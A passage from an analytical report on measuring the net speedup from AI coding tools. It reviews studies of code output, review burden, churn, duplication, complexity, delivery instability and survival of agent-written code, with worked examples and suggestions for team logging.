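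Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences, which compares how a firm changes after adopting an AI tool with how other firms change over the same period. This works if the adopters would have changed in a similar way to the other firms without the tool. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the timing of adoption depends heavily on legal approval, security checks and trials, whose length varies between firms for reasons unrelated to growth. The comparison would be misleading if firms tended to buy agents just as they began a major expansion.

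Early coding assistants, which mainly suggest code as a developer types, had small effects. Agents had larger ones, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These are averages for whole firms, including staff who did not use the tools, so the effect on active users may be larger.

Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting Jira issues, which firms close once the work is in use, and epics, which represent whole projects or features. Neither increased by a statistically significant amount, and for agents the results ruled out a gain above 12%. The researchers also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, to check whether firms were completing larger issues rather than more of them, and found no sign of this.

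Review absorbed much of the difference. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting the news site Ars Technica's coverage of the August version, reports that after firms adopted agents, the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, and the share of workers doing reviews rose by 14%. About 80% of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments.

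In November, Chen and Stratton revised the paper with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Not significant; gains above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
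| Review time | +49% until merge | +56.1% until approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for finished issues is higher than the maximum in the August version, so the claim that agents produce more code but no more software looks out of date. However, the gain in issues is only about a third of the gain in lines of code.

In the most useful new estimates for assessing net speedup, coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The percentage change is larger for review, but most teams spend less time on review than on coding. A team that spent 10 hours on coding for every 2 on review would save about 2.3 hours of coding and add about 0.9 hours of review.

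The 56.1% increase in review time should not be counted as labour, because it includes waiting. According to Woodruff, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and active review took 58.5% longer.

The slower reviews may have protected quality, since bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had expected reviewers to approve more code with little scrutiny, took this as evidence that they were catching the extra faults. He also warned that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures, on which the paper has no data.

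Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem quickly. In 82.8% of cases the reviewer already knew the code, and new staff need time to learn it. Using a model, Chen and Stratton project that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review stays at its current speed, but will rise by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. These are long projections from a short period of data, but they show how much output depends on review speed.

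Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, similarly found that a cumulative gain of 180% in coding shrank to 50% for the number of projects and 30% for releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula shows what this implies. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

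Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%. This report assumes equal weights for illustration, but with any elasticity this low, extra AI effort soon adds little unless human work such as review also speeds up.

Limited growth in output does not prove that the net speedup is small. A firm may use the hours it saves for planning or training, or may not need more features. Reading a 13.7% rise in closed issues as a net speedup of 1.14 therefore requires knowing how many hours the work took.

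### What METR's trials timed

METR measured the hours developers spent on tasks in randomised trials. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the tools tested are now well over a year old.

A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February. The last column of the table below converts the change in task time into a speedup.

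| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both later intervals include zero speedup, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. The data exclude developers who declined to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which would have shown the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

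Unfinished tasks caused another problem. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If developers tend to abandon the slowest tasks, the average time without AI looks too short and the speedup too small.

The trials cover only part of the net calculation. Developers recorded how long they took to complete each task, so the time includes prompting, correcting the AI's output and any debugging before they considered the task finished. It excludes colleagues' review time, repairs to faults found after completion, and later maintenance. Revisions after a review count only if the developer made them before recording the task as finished.

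The slowdown in early 2025 therefore appeared before any long-term maintenance was counted. Including it could raise or lower the later speedups, depending on whether the AI-assisted code needed more or less maintenance. Some developers told METR that their code quality, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions, so the finished tasks were not always of equal value.

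### Patches that pass tests but fail review

Some speedup figures count a task as finished once the code passes automated tests. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, to see how far passing tests falls short of acceptance. In the benchmark, an AI model writes a patch (a set of code changes) to solve each problem, and automated tests check whether it works.

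For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told who had written which. They would have merged only about 68% of the human-written patches. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR used 68% as the baseline. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would receive an adjusted score of 50% (34/68).

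After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automated tests did. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, so almost a third of that gap came from holding AI-written patches to a standard that human-written ones also failed to meet.

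A rejected patch may need a few minutes of tidying or a complete rewrite. Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. With newer Claude models, more of the failures concerned only code quality, which usually takes less time to fix. METR also tried a more lenient standard, passing any patch that the maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The results were similar, so strictness about final details does not explain the gap.

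The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not regard the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates are not a reliable guide to current agents. METR found weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but this depended on which models it included.

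An earlier METR review covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff judged the code. Its tasks were also much harder, and their human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later review. Because of these differences, we cannot tell from the two reviews whether agents improved in between.

Counting the time spent fixing rejected patches can lower a measured speedup. Suppose ten patches take 20 hours by hand and 2.5 hours with an agent, a gross speedup of 8. Reviewers send back six of the agent's patches and three of the hand-written ones, and each rejected patch takes an hour to fix. The totals are then 23 hours by hand and 8.5 with the agent, so the speedup falls to 2.7, before counting the reviewers' time. Counting repairs only for the agent's patches would give 2.4.

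### What a team should log

A team can collect most of the data it needs without asking everyone to account for every minute, because its systems already store dates, comments, builds and reverts. It mainly needs to add the purpose of each change, the human time it takes and a link between each repair and the change that made it necessary.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The feature or task each change belongs to | One task may need several small changes or a single large one |
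| Which AI tool the author used, if any, and for how much of the work | Results differ widely between tools |
| Author's time, including prompting and discarded attempts | Failed attempts leave little trace in the merged code |
| Each reviewer's active time, and whether a person reviewed the change at all | Comment counts and time to merge are poor substitutes for hours |
| Build failures that needed a person's attention | An agent may fix the others alone |
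| Time spent on each repair or revert, with its cause and the original change | A one-line fix can take a day to find |
| Model usage and computing costs | These costs do not appear in working hours |

Timing a random sample of tasks is usually enough, as long as it includes work done with and without AI. The team should add up the time spent on each task before comparing the two groups. Suppose a typical feature takes two large changes with AI, each needing 45 minutes of review, or five small changes by hand, each needing 20 minutes. With AI, review takes 2.25 times as long per change but slightly less time per feature, at 90 minutes instead of 100.

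The log should continue after the merge, with the same observation window for both kinds of work. Whoever fixes a fault should record the change that introduced it, even if someone else wrote that change or the fix took only a few minutes.

Ideally, a team starts logging before it adopts a new tool. If it already uses AI for nearly everything, it can randomly choose a few tasks to do without AI, but it should choose them from a list developers drew up in advance. Otherwise developers may leave out the tasks that AI does best, as they did in METR's trial. The log should also include abandoned tasks and the hours spent on them.

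## Measuring churn, duplication and complexity after AI adoption

Most large studies of AI and code quality use version control history, because few teams log their working hours but almost every team has years of commits. Researchers can calculate from it how much new code developers soon rewrite, how much code duplicates other code, and how complex a project has become. These measures can't be used directly in the net speedup formula, but they can suggest whether rework and maintenance per unit of output have risen, and by roughly how much.

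### How GitClear sorts changed lines

The most widely quoted churn figures come from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code history. Most such tools record each change only as an addition or a deletion. GitClear uses six categories, which *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) defines roughly as follows.

| Category | What counts | Example from the statement page |
|---|---|---|
| Added | A new line that is more than a small edit of an old one | The first version of the page |
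| Deleted | A removed line that does not return within two weeks | Removing an unused button |
| Updated | An existing line with about three words or fewer changed | Reversing the sort order |
| Moved | A line cut from one file or function and pasted unchanged into another | Putting the tax routine in a shared file |
| Copied | The same line committed to several files or functions at once | Pasting date-formatting code into three files |
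| Find and replace | The same text replaced consistently in at least three places | Renaming "client" to "customer" |

The six shares add up to 100%, because GitClear leaves out trivial changes such as spacing. Churn is a separate label that overlaps with them. A line counts as churned if a developer pushes it to the team's repository and someone then reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. Harding and Kloster interpret churn as code that was incomplete or wrong when its author committed it. This interpretation is too strict for changes such as the reordered purchase list.

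Some of the categories are also narrower than their names suggest. Copied lines include only repeats within a single commit. If an AI tool writes a second tax routine in slightly different words, or repeats code that someone committed last year, GitClear records it as added. GitClear uses moved lines as its main sign of reuse, because developers often move code when they turn it into a shared component. But a developer who connects a new page to an existing routine also reuses code, without moving any lines.

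### From the first churn warning to the 2026 study

Harding and Kloster analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. About two-thirds came from companies that had agreed to share anonymised data and the rest from open-source projects. The table below shows their main results, followed by newer GitClear figures from LeadDev's slide deck *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025).

| Year | Added | Moved | Copied | Churn |
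|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39.2% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 39.5% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 41.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 42.3% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| 2024 (projection from January 2024) | 43.6% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| 2022 (2025 slides) | 40.9% | 20.6% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 (2025 slides) | 44.3% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 5.1% |

The 2024 report became known for its projection that churn would reach 7.1% that year, double the 2021 level. Harding and Kloster asked an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the values for 2022 and 2023, but two points are not enough to determine a quadratic. The result was in effect a straight line that repeated the previous year's increase of about 1.6 percentage points. The model's output included a warning that the method could lead to large errors.

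The slides put churn at 5.1% in 2025, well below the level projected for 2024. However, they give 3.3% for 2022, where the earlier report gave 4.0%, so GitClear must have changed its sample or its method. Within the newer series, churn rose by about 55% from 2022 to 2025, a considerable increase but smaller than the doubling that many people quoted.

The shift from moving code to copying it went further than projected. In GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), which covers 211 million changed lines, copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time in 2024. Bowley reports in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* that the share of moved lines fell below 10% that year, down 44% from 2023. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) adds that duplicated blocks of at least five lines became eight times as frequent during 2024.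 Copied lines as a share of all changes grew much more slowly, so the eightfold rise probably started from a low base.

The share of moved lines can fall because developers add more code, even if they move as much as before. In the raw counts that Harding and Kloster published, the moved share fell by about a third between 2020 and 2023, but the number of moved lines per developer fell by only 8%, from 453 to 417 a year. Added lines per developer rose by 47%.

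Dilution is a less plausible explanation for the later figures. If the amount of moved code had stayed the same, all other changes would have had to grow 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025 for the moved share to fall from 20.6% to 6.9%. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports that median developer productivity rose 9% over that period. GitClear doesn't measure productivity in raw lines, but the gap is so large that developers in the sample almost certainly moved less code.

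The largest GitClear study so far covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these changes from the earlier baseline:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of at least five lines | +81% |
| Moved lines | −70% |
| Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year | −74% |
| Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
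| Code that suppresses errors | +47% |

William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, said churn had risen "only somewhat". Early warnings were about code that developers had to rewrite within days, but the newer figures suggest more trouble with code that nobody rewrites. Suppose some refunds in the online shop have no date. If the program stopped with an error message, the developer would find the problem in the first week. If it suppressed the error and skipped those refunds, the total would be wrong, and nobody might notice until a customer complained months later. In the net speedup formula, code that hides errors like this lowers early rework and raises expected maintenance, so a two-week window would make it look better than it is.

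### Ninefold churn and the output that came with it

GitClear's yearly reports did not identify which developers used AI. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, January 2026) compared developers by their AI use, using records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The data covered 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial software teams between September and December 2025. Harding reported that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn.

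People who write more code usually rewrite more of it, so a speedup should be judged by churn per unit of lasting output. Dividing the ninefold churn figure by 10, the top of the output range, gives 0.9, a slight improvement. Dividing it by 4, the bottom of the range, gives 2.25, a clear deterioration. However, the 0.9 result mixes two groups, because the ninefold churn belongs to those Harding calls regular users, while the tenfold output belongs to the much smaller group of power users.

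The next table keeps the groups apart. Diff Delta is GitClear's own score for the amount of substantial, lasting change in a codebase.

| Per developer and week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Ratio to non-users | 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Churn per unit of output was therefore higher in both groups, and the apparent improvement to 0.9 came from combining them. Harding's own calculation for regular users gives 2.24, using a broader measure of output. The figure for power users is less reliable because there were few of them.

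Using total churn instead of churn per unit can reverse the result of a speedup calculation. In the earlier worked example, a unit of output needed 3 hours of rework without AI, and the entries other than rework came to 11 hours with AI. The table below assumes that rework hours rise in proportion to churn.

| Factor applied to rework | Rework with AI | Total with AI | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
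| 9 (total churn, regular users) | 27 hours | 38 hours | 0.53 |
| 2.25 (per unit, regular users) | 6.75 hours | 17.75 hours | 1.13 |
| 1.4 (per unit, power users) | 4.2 hours | 15.2 hours | 1.32 |

Only the first row shows a slowdown, and it is wrong because it counts the churn from more than four units of output against one unit. The other rows may still be too pessimistic, because when an agent rewrites its own code an hour after committing it, the lines count as churn even though the developer may have spent only a minute on the request.

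Harding did not conclude that AI had made anyone four times as productive. Senior engineers adopt new tools early and write more code anyway, as do developers at start-ups, where the median developer produces 89% more durable code than at a large enterprise. People also use AI more in weeks when they have few meetings and plenty to build. Harding found that regular users produced about 25% more than they had in the same weeks a year earlier. Many of them probably used some AI in 2024 too, so this measures a year's change in tools and habits rather than the full effect of AI.

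The 25% gain and the ninefold churn are not directly comparable. The gain compares developers with their former selves, while the churn figure compares them with other people, who have different jobs and write far less code. To subtract churn from the 25%, an analyst needs to know how much code the same developers churned a year earlier.

### What a trend across all projects cannot show

Harding and Kloster reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot's prevalence. They calculated it from only one value per year from 2020 to 2023, and they had estimated the prevalence themselves, at 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything that rose slowly and then quickly over those years would correlate strongly with churn.

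The projects in the sample also changed. GitClear analysed 497 repositories in 2020 and 1,294 in 2023. Suppose the projects already in the data kept their churn at 4% and supplied three-quarters of the changed lines in 2023, while newly added projects churned 10% of theirs. The average would rise to 5.5%, the figure GitClear found, although no project had become worse. Young projects often churn a lot because their developers are still trying things out. Bowley mentions another possible cause, the large layoffs at technology companies in the same period, which may have left fewer people with time to tidy code.

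The 2026 study has a similar problem. AI-assisted commits made up about a quarter of the total, yet the share of moved lines fell by 70%. If AI-assisted commits were as large as other commits and contained no moved lines, they would lower that share by only a quarter, assuming the rest stayed the same. To account for the whole fall, they would have to be about seven times as large as other commits. More likely, much AI use went undetected, or developers also changed how they worked without AI.

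GitClear has a commercial interest in these findings because its products measure churn and duplication, and it recommends in its reports that managers monitor both. That doesn't make the data wrong, and the company has also published results that favour AI, including higher output and more test code among regular users. But the most quoted figures depend on GitClear's own categories and private data, so outsiders can repeat little of the analysis. Establishing whether AI caused the changes requires a comparison with similar projects that did not adopt the same tool.

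### The Cursor study

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, made such a comparison for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers can add a file of instructions for Cursor to their project, so the researchers searched GitHub for these files and took the date of the first one in each project as the date of adoption. They kept only projects that at least ten users had bookmarked, to exclude exercises and toys. This left 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

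Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others, so for each project that adopted Cursor, the researchers looked for three that had not but had seemed about as likely to. The matches had to use the same programming language. The researchers estimated the likelihood of adoption from a project's age and monthly activity, including the most recent six months in detail, to match growing projects with other growing projects. Some adopters shared matches, so the comparison group contained 1,380 projects.

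The study then used difference-in-differences, the method Chen and Stratton applied to firms. Suppose a project has 1,000 code warnings before it adopts Cursor and 1,500 six months later, while similar projects go from 1,000 to 1,200. Warnings in the adopting project rose by 50%, but they would probably have risen by 20% anyway. The estimated effect is therefore a 25% increase (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

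With hundreds of projects adopting at different times, the calculation takes two steps. He and colleagues first fitted a model to all the months without Cursor:

Expected outcome = project's usual level + general level that month + effect of project characteristics

The characteristics included lines of code, age and number of contributors. The model then predicted what each adopter's outcomes would have been in the months after adoption if it had not adopted Cursor. The effect is the average difference between the actual and predicted values. Since the outcomes are in logarithms, an average difference of 0.348 in complexity corresponds to an increase of e^0.348 − 1, or about 42%.

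The researchers checked whether the matched projects were a fair comparison by looking for divergence between the two groups from six to two months before adoption. They found none that was significant in any of the five outcomes.

Output rose sharply but briefly. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that the study found no significant gain in either measure. Averaged over all months after adoption, lines added were 29% higher and commits hardly changed.

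The effects on the code lasted longer. SonarQube, which scans code for likely faults and poor style, gave 30% more warnings on average. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, was 42% higher. The 7% rise in the share of duplicated lines was not statistically significant. This weakens the case that AI caused the steep rise in GitClear's duplication figures, although the two measures differ and duplication may have risen modestly among heavy Cursor users.

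Many of the additional warnings were about problems that are easy to fix or do little harm if ignored. In a sample of about 195,000 warnings, the largest increases were in those about naming conventions, leftover code, complexity and style. New warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 per project per month, and those about security rose from 1.8 to 3.8. Warnings about outdated programming interfaces fell. These are simple before-and-after averages without a comparison group, but they show why an analyst should not give every warning the same weight.

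### How much more complex the code became, and what it cost

The complexity score is a total for the whole codebase, so it grows as the project grows. A project with 100 functions that each score 5 has a total of 500. If the team adds 40 functions with the same score, the total rises by 40%, although no function has become harder to read.

He and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that better accounted for how a project's size, speed and complexity develop together. Fast work may make code more complex, and complex code may slow the work. To separate these effects, the researchers used values from two and three months earlier, which the current month's events cannot have influenced. In this analysis, growth of the codebase explained most of the rise in warnings, and Cursor had no significant effect of its own on them. Its effect on complexity remained but was only 9%.

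The difference between 42% and 9% matters for a net speedup because the formula uses added work per unit of output. Most of the 42% seems to come from having more code. If the extra code provides useful functions, maintaining it is a normal part of having them. The 9% is closer to a penalty for using AI.

The second analysis also estimated how much complexity and warnings slow later work. According to the paper's text, lines added fall by 64.5% in the following month if complexity doubles, and by 50.3% if warnings double. The published coefficients, −0.718 and −0.588, imply smaller falls if both sides of the model are in logarithms, as the paper's other calculations suggest. Doubling complexity would then multiply lines added by 2^−0.718, or 0.61, a fall of 39%, and doubling warnings would reduce them by about 33%.

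| Estimated rise in complexity | Effect on lines added the next month |
|---|---|
| 9% (second analysis) | 1.09^−0.718 = 0.94, a fall of 6% |
| 42% (main analysis) | 1.42^−0.718 = 0.78, a fall of 22% |

Churn, duplication and complexity give rough estimates of how much technical debt slows later work. Converting that slowdown into hours requires further assumptions about how long it lasts and who works on the affected code. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, because a team that spends a month simplifying its code adds few lines.

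Even the larger fall is too small to explain why the gain in output disappeared within two months. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300%, or warnings by about 500%, to cancel the benefit of Cursor. They think it more likely that many developers tried the tool with enthusiasm, became frustrated with it on harder tasks and used it less. Output did remain higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. The gain may therefore have faded more because developers stopped using Cursor than because it damaged their code.

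### How firm the Cursor results are

An appendix to the study repeats the main analysis with two other common versions of difference-in-differences. The output results agree in direction, but the quality results do not.

| Outcome | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
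| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can give biased results when projects adopt at different times. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method avoids this bias, but it estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, and many of those groups contained fewer than 100 projects. He et al. suspect that these small groups caused it to miss a real effect. They still advise caution about the quality results, which is right because the sign of the estimate depends on the method.

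The instruction files are also an imperfect sign of use. One contributor may have added the file and tried Cursor for a week while everyone else worked as before, which would make the measured effects too small. The effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited these files made at least 80% of the commits. Some projects in the comparison group will have used other AI tools, and 382 of the adopters showed possible signs of using them too. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, when many developers already had some AI help.

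Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors. Volunteers can drop a tool they dislike, and a three-person project may have no regular review. Companies often have more review and more pressure to keep using tools they have paid for. Cursor's agent became its default mode only in February 2025, and the data end that August. The study is good evidence on early agents in small open-source projects, but its percentages are not a reliable basis for calculations by a team using late-2026 tools.

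### Duplication and later fixes in labelled AI code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared pieces of code instead of whole projects. They searched GitHub code dating up to the end of 2025 for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment referred to. A manual check found that 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were correctly identified. For each piece, they looked for one or two human-written pieces of similar length in the same project and language, dating from before the project's first known use of AI.

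The researchers found that 14.3% of lines in the AI-generated files were duplicates, compared with 27.6% in the human-written ones, which contradicts the usual account that AI increases duplication. Nearly all of the difference came from code repeated across files. The researchers had matched each AI-generated piece with up to two human-written ones, which could have inflated the human figure, but the result was similar when they kept only one match. AI-generated code also triggered fewer security scanner warnings than human-written code (10.0 per thousand lines against 13.6) and differed little in structure or complexity.

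The findings from GitClear and from Mao and colleagues could both be right. GitClear counts copying as it happens, across all the code developers commit. Mao and colleagues examined code, mostly from ChatGPT, that someone had chosen to label as AI-generated. A developer who adds such a label may also check the code more carefully than one who accepts an agent's changes to twenty files. The labelled code entered projects in small commits, so we may learn little from it about agents that build whole features.

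The study's results on later changes are less favourable to AI. Seven days after a commit, AI-involved and human-written code differed little. After 30 and 90 days, developers had returned to the AI-involved code more often, more people had worked on it and more of its lines had changed. Commits that mentioned a fix were also slightly more common. A minority of commits with repeated follow-up work accounted for most of these differences, so an average per commit doesn't show that most AI-involved code needed little attention.

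The choice of comparison code may explain part of the difference. Mao and colleagues took the human-written code from stable periods, when a project was neither growing nor shrinking much. They did not restrict the AI-involved code in this way, so some of it may come from busier periods, when developers were changing everything more often. Still, the delay is a good reason to follow code for longer than GitClear's two weeks. Studies that track individual lines can do this more precisely, because they record when each line changes or disappears.

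### DORA's survey results on instability and rework

Code history does not show whether a change caused problems for users. DORA, a research programme at Google, asks about this in a yearly survey of people who build and run software. Its measure of delivery instability combines two rates. The change failure rate is the share of releases that need immediate repair. The rework rate is the share of releases that were unplanned and had to be made because users ran into a fault.

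In early 2024 Harding and Kloster predicted that rising churn would show up in DORA's next results as more failed changes. LeadDev reports that the 2024 survey did associate a 25% increase in AI use with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, along with faster code review and better documentation. According to GitClear's summary of the 2025 results, AI's estimated effect on instability was 0.1, the second-largest after its effect of 0.17 on individual effectiveness. LeadDev writes that DORA's 2026 analysis of the return on AI investment again linked AI use to instability.

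The 0.1 appears to be a standardised effect, meaning that respondents whose AI use is one standard deviation higher report instability that is a tenth of a standard deviation higher. It does not mean 10% more failures. The association is weak, but its direction has been the same for several years. The survey can't establish the cause, since teams under pressure to release quickly may both use more AI and have more failures. Respondents also judge their own teams from memory.

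A team can work out its rework rate from its release records and use it to estimate the rework entry in a speedup calculation, which the combined measure cannot supply. Suppose that before adopting AI the team made 20 releases a month, of which 2 were unplanned fixes, and that it now makes 30, of which 4 are fixes. The rework rate has risen from 10% to 13.3%. Fixes per planned release is a better comparison, because the total includes the fixes themselves. That ratio has risen by 38%, from 2 ÷ 18 to 4 ÷ 26. If each fix takes as long as before, 3 hours of rework per unit of output become about 4.2. The team should check that assumption against its time log, because an agent may make the average fix quicker, while suppressed errors may make the remaining faults harder to find.

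## Comparing how long AI-written and human-written code lasts

Survival analysis follows every line of code for as long as the data allow, not just for the two weeks GitClear uses. Its results could help estimate rework and maintenance in the net speedup formula, but they depend heavily on how researchers measure survival.

### How survival analysis works for code

A line of code's survival time starts when a project merges the pull request that adds it and ends when a later commit changes or deletes it for any reason. Many lines are still unchanged when researchers stop collecting data, so their full survival times are unknown. Statisticians call these lines censored. The analysis counts a censored line as unchanged up to its last day of observation and assumes nothing about what happens to it afterwards.

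Suppose a team follows ten lines that it merged on different dates. Developers change one line 10 days after its merge, two lines after 30 days and one line after 90 days. Data collection ends when one of the other lines is 20 days old and three are 60 days old. The survival estimate falls with each change:

Survival after a change = survival before it × (1 − lines changed ÷ lines still under observation)

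| Days after merge | Lines still under observation | Lines changed | Survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 90% × 6/8 = 67.5% |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 67.5% × 2/3 = 45% |

These estimates form a Kaplan–Meier curve when plotted over time. The team would overestimate survival at 60% if it counted the four censored lines as survivors, and underestimate it at 33% if it left them out.

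To compare two groups, researchers use the hazard, the chance that a line still unchanged will change on a given day. The hazard ratio is the hazard for agent code divided by the hazard for human-written code, so a value below 1 means that agent code lasts longer. If 2 in every 1,000 unchanged human-written lines change each day and the hazard ratio is 0.8, then 1.6 in every 1,000 unchanged agent lines change each day. After 150 days, about 74% of the human-written lines and 79% of the agent lines would still be unchanged, so a hazard ratio of 0.8 does not mean that 20% more code survives.

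### The Concordia study of 215 repositories

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether agent code is disposable, meaning quickly merged but soon rewritten. They used AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests that identifies agent code from metadata such as bot accounts and branch names. They took 2,802 merged pull requests (1,470 by agents and 1,332 by people) from 215 repositories and followed the added lines until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months of follow-up. The labels are good but not perfect. A manual check of 325 agent pull requests found that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them.

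Some projects rewrite all their code more often than others, so the main analysis compared agent code only with human-written code in the same repository. It also gave every pull request equal weight. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an example of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

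By the end of 2025, 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human-written lines had changed. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). This is good evidence that agent code isn't disposable, at least when it has passed review.

However, the advantage appeared late. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days and fell to 0.65 only after day 90. Over the first 150 days, agent lines stayed unchanged for an average of just 2.2 days longer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 0.83 therefore does not justify lowering a team's estimate of early rework.

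The result also varied between agents. Code from GitHub Copilot (0.75) and OpenAI Codex (0.69) lasted longer than human-written code. Code from Devin, which Cognition offers as an autonomous engineer, lasted about as long (0.95). Timing may explain part of this difference, because Devin's code also lasted longer (0.61) among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025 onwards. When every line counted equally, the ratio for all agents was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

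### The same lines in 88 analyses

In November 2026, the group's follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), reanalysed the same lines to test how much such choices matter. It reports 88 analyses, each with a different combination of defensible choices. Half cover Devin, and half cover four agents that work under closer human supervision: Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

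| Agent code compared with human-written code | Lasts longer | No significant difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents, clustered by repository | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin, clustered by repository | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Devin, every line treated as independent | 16 | 6 | 22 |

The two rows for Devin differ only in how the researchers calculated uncertainty. A single commit can change thousands of lines, for instance when a team reformats its code, so treating each line as independent evidence can make almost any difference look statistically significant. In one analysis, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when every line was treated as independent. Clustering by repository, which accounts for the tendency of lines in one project to change together, widened the interval to 0.43–1.89.

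The researchers also shuffled the agent and human labels 500 times to see how often differences would appear by chance. Human-supervised code lasted longer in more analyses than expected by chance, and 42 of its 44 hazard ratios were below 1. The number of analyses in which Devin's code changed sooner was no higher than with shuffled labels.

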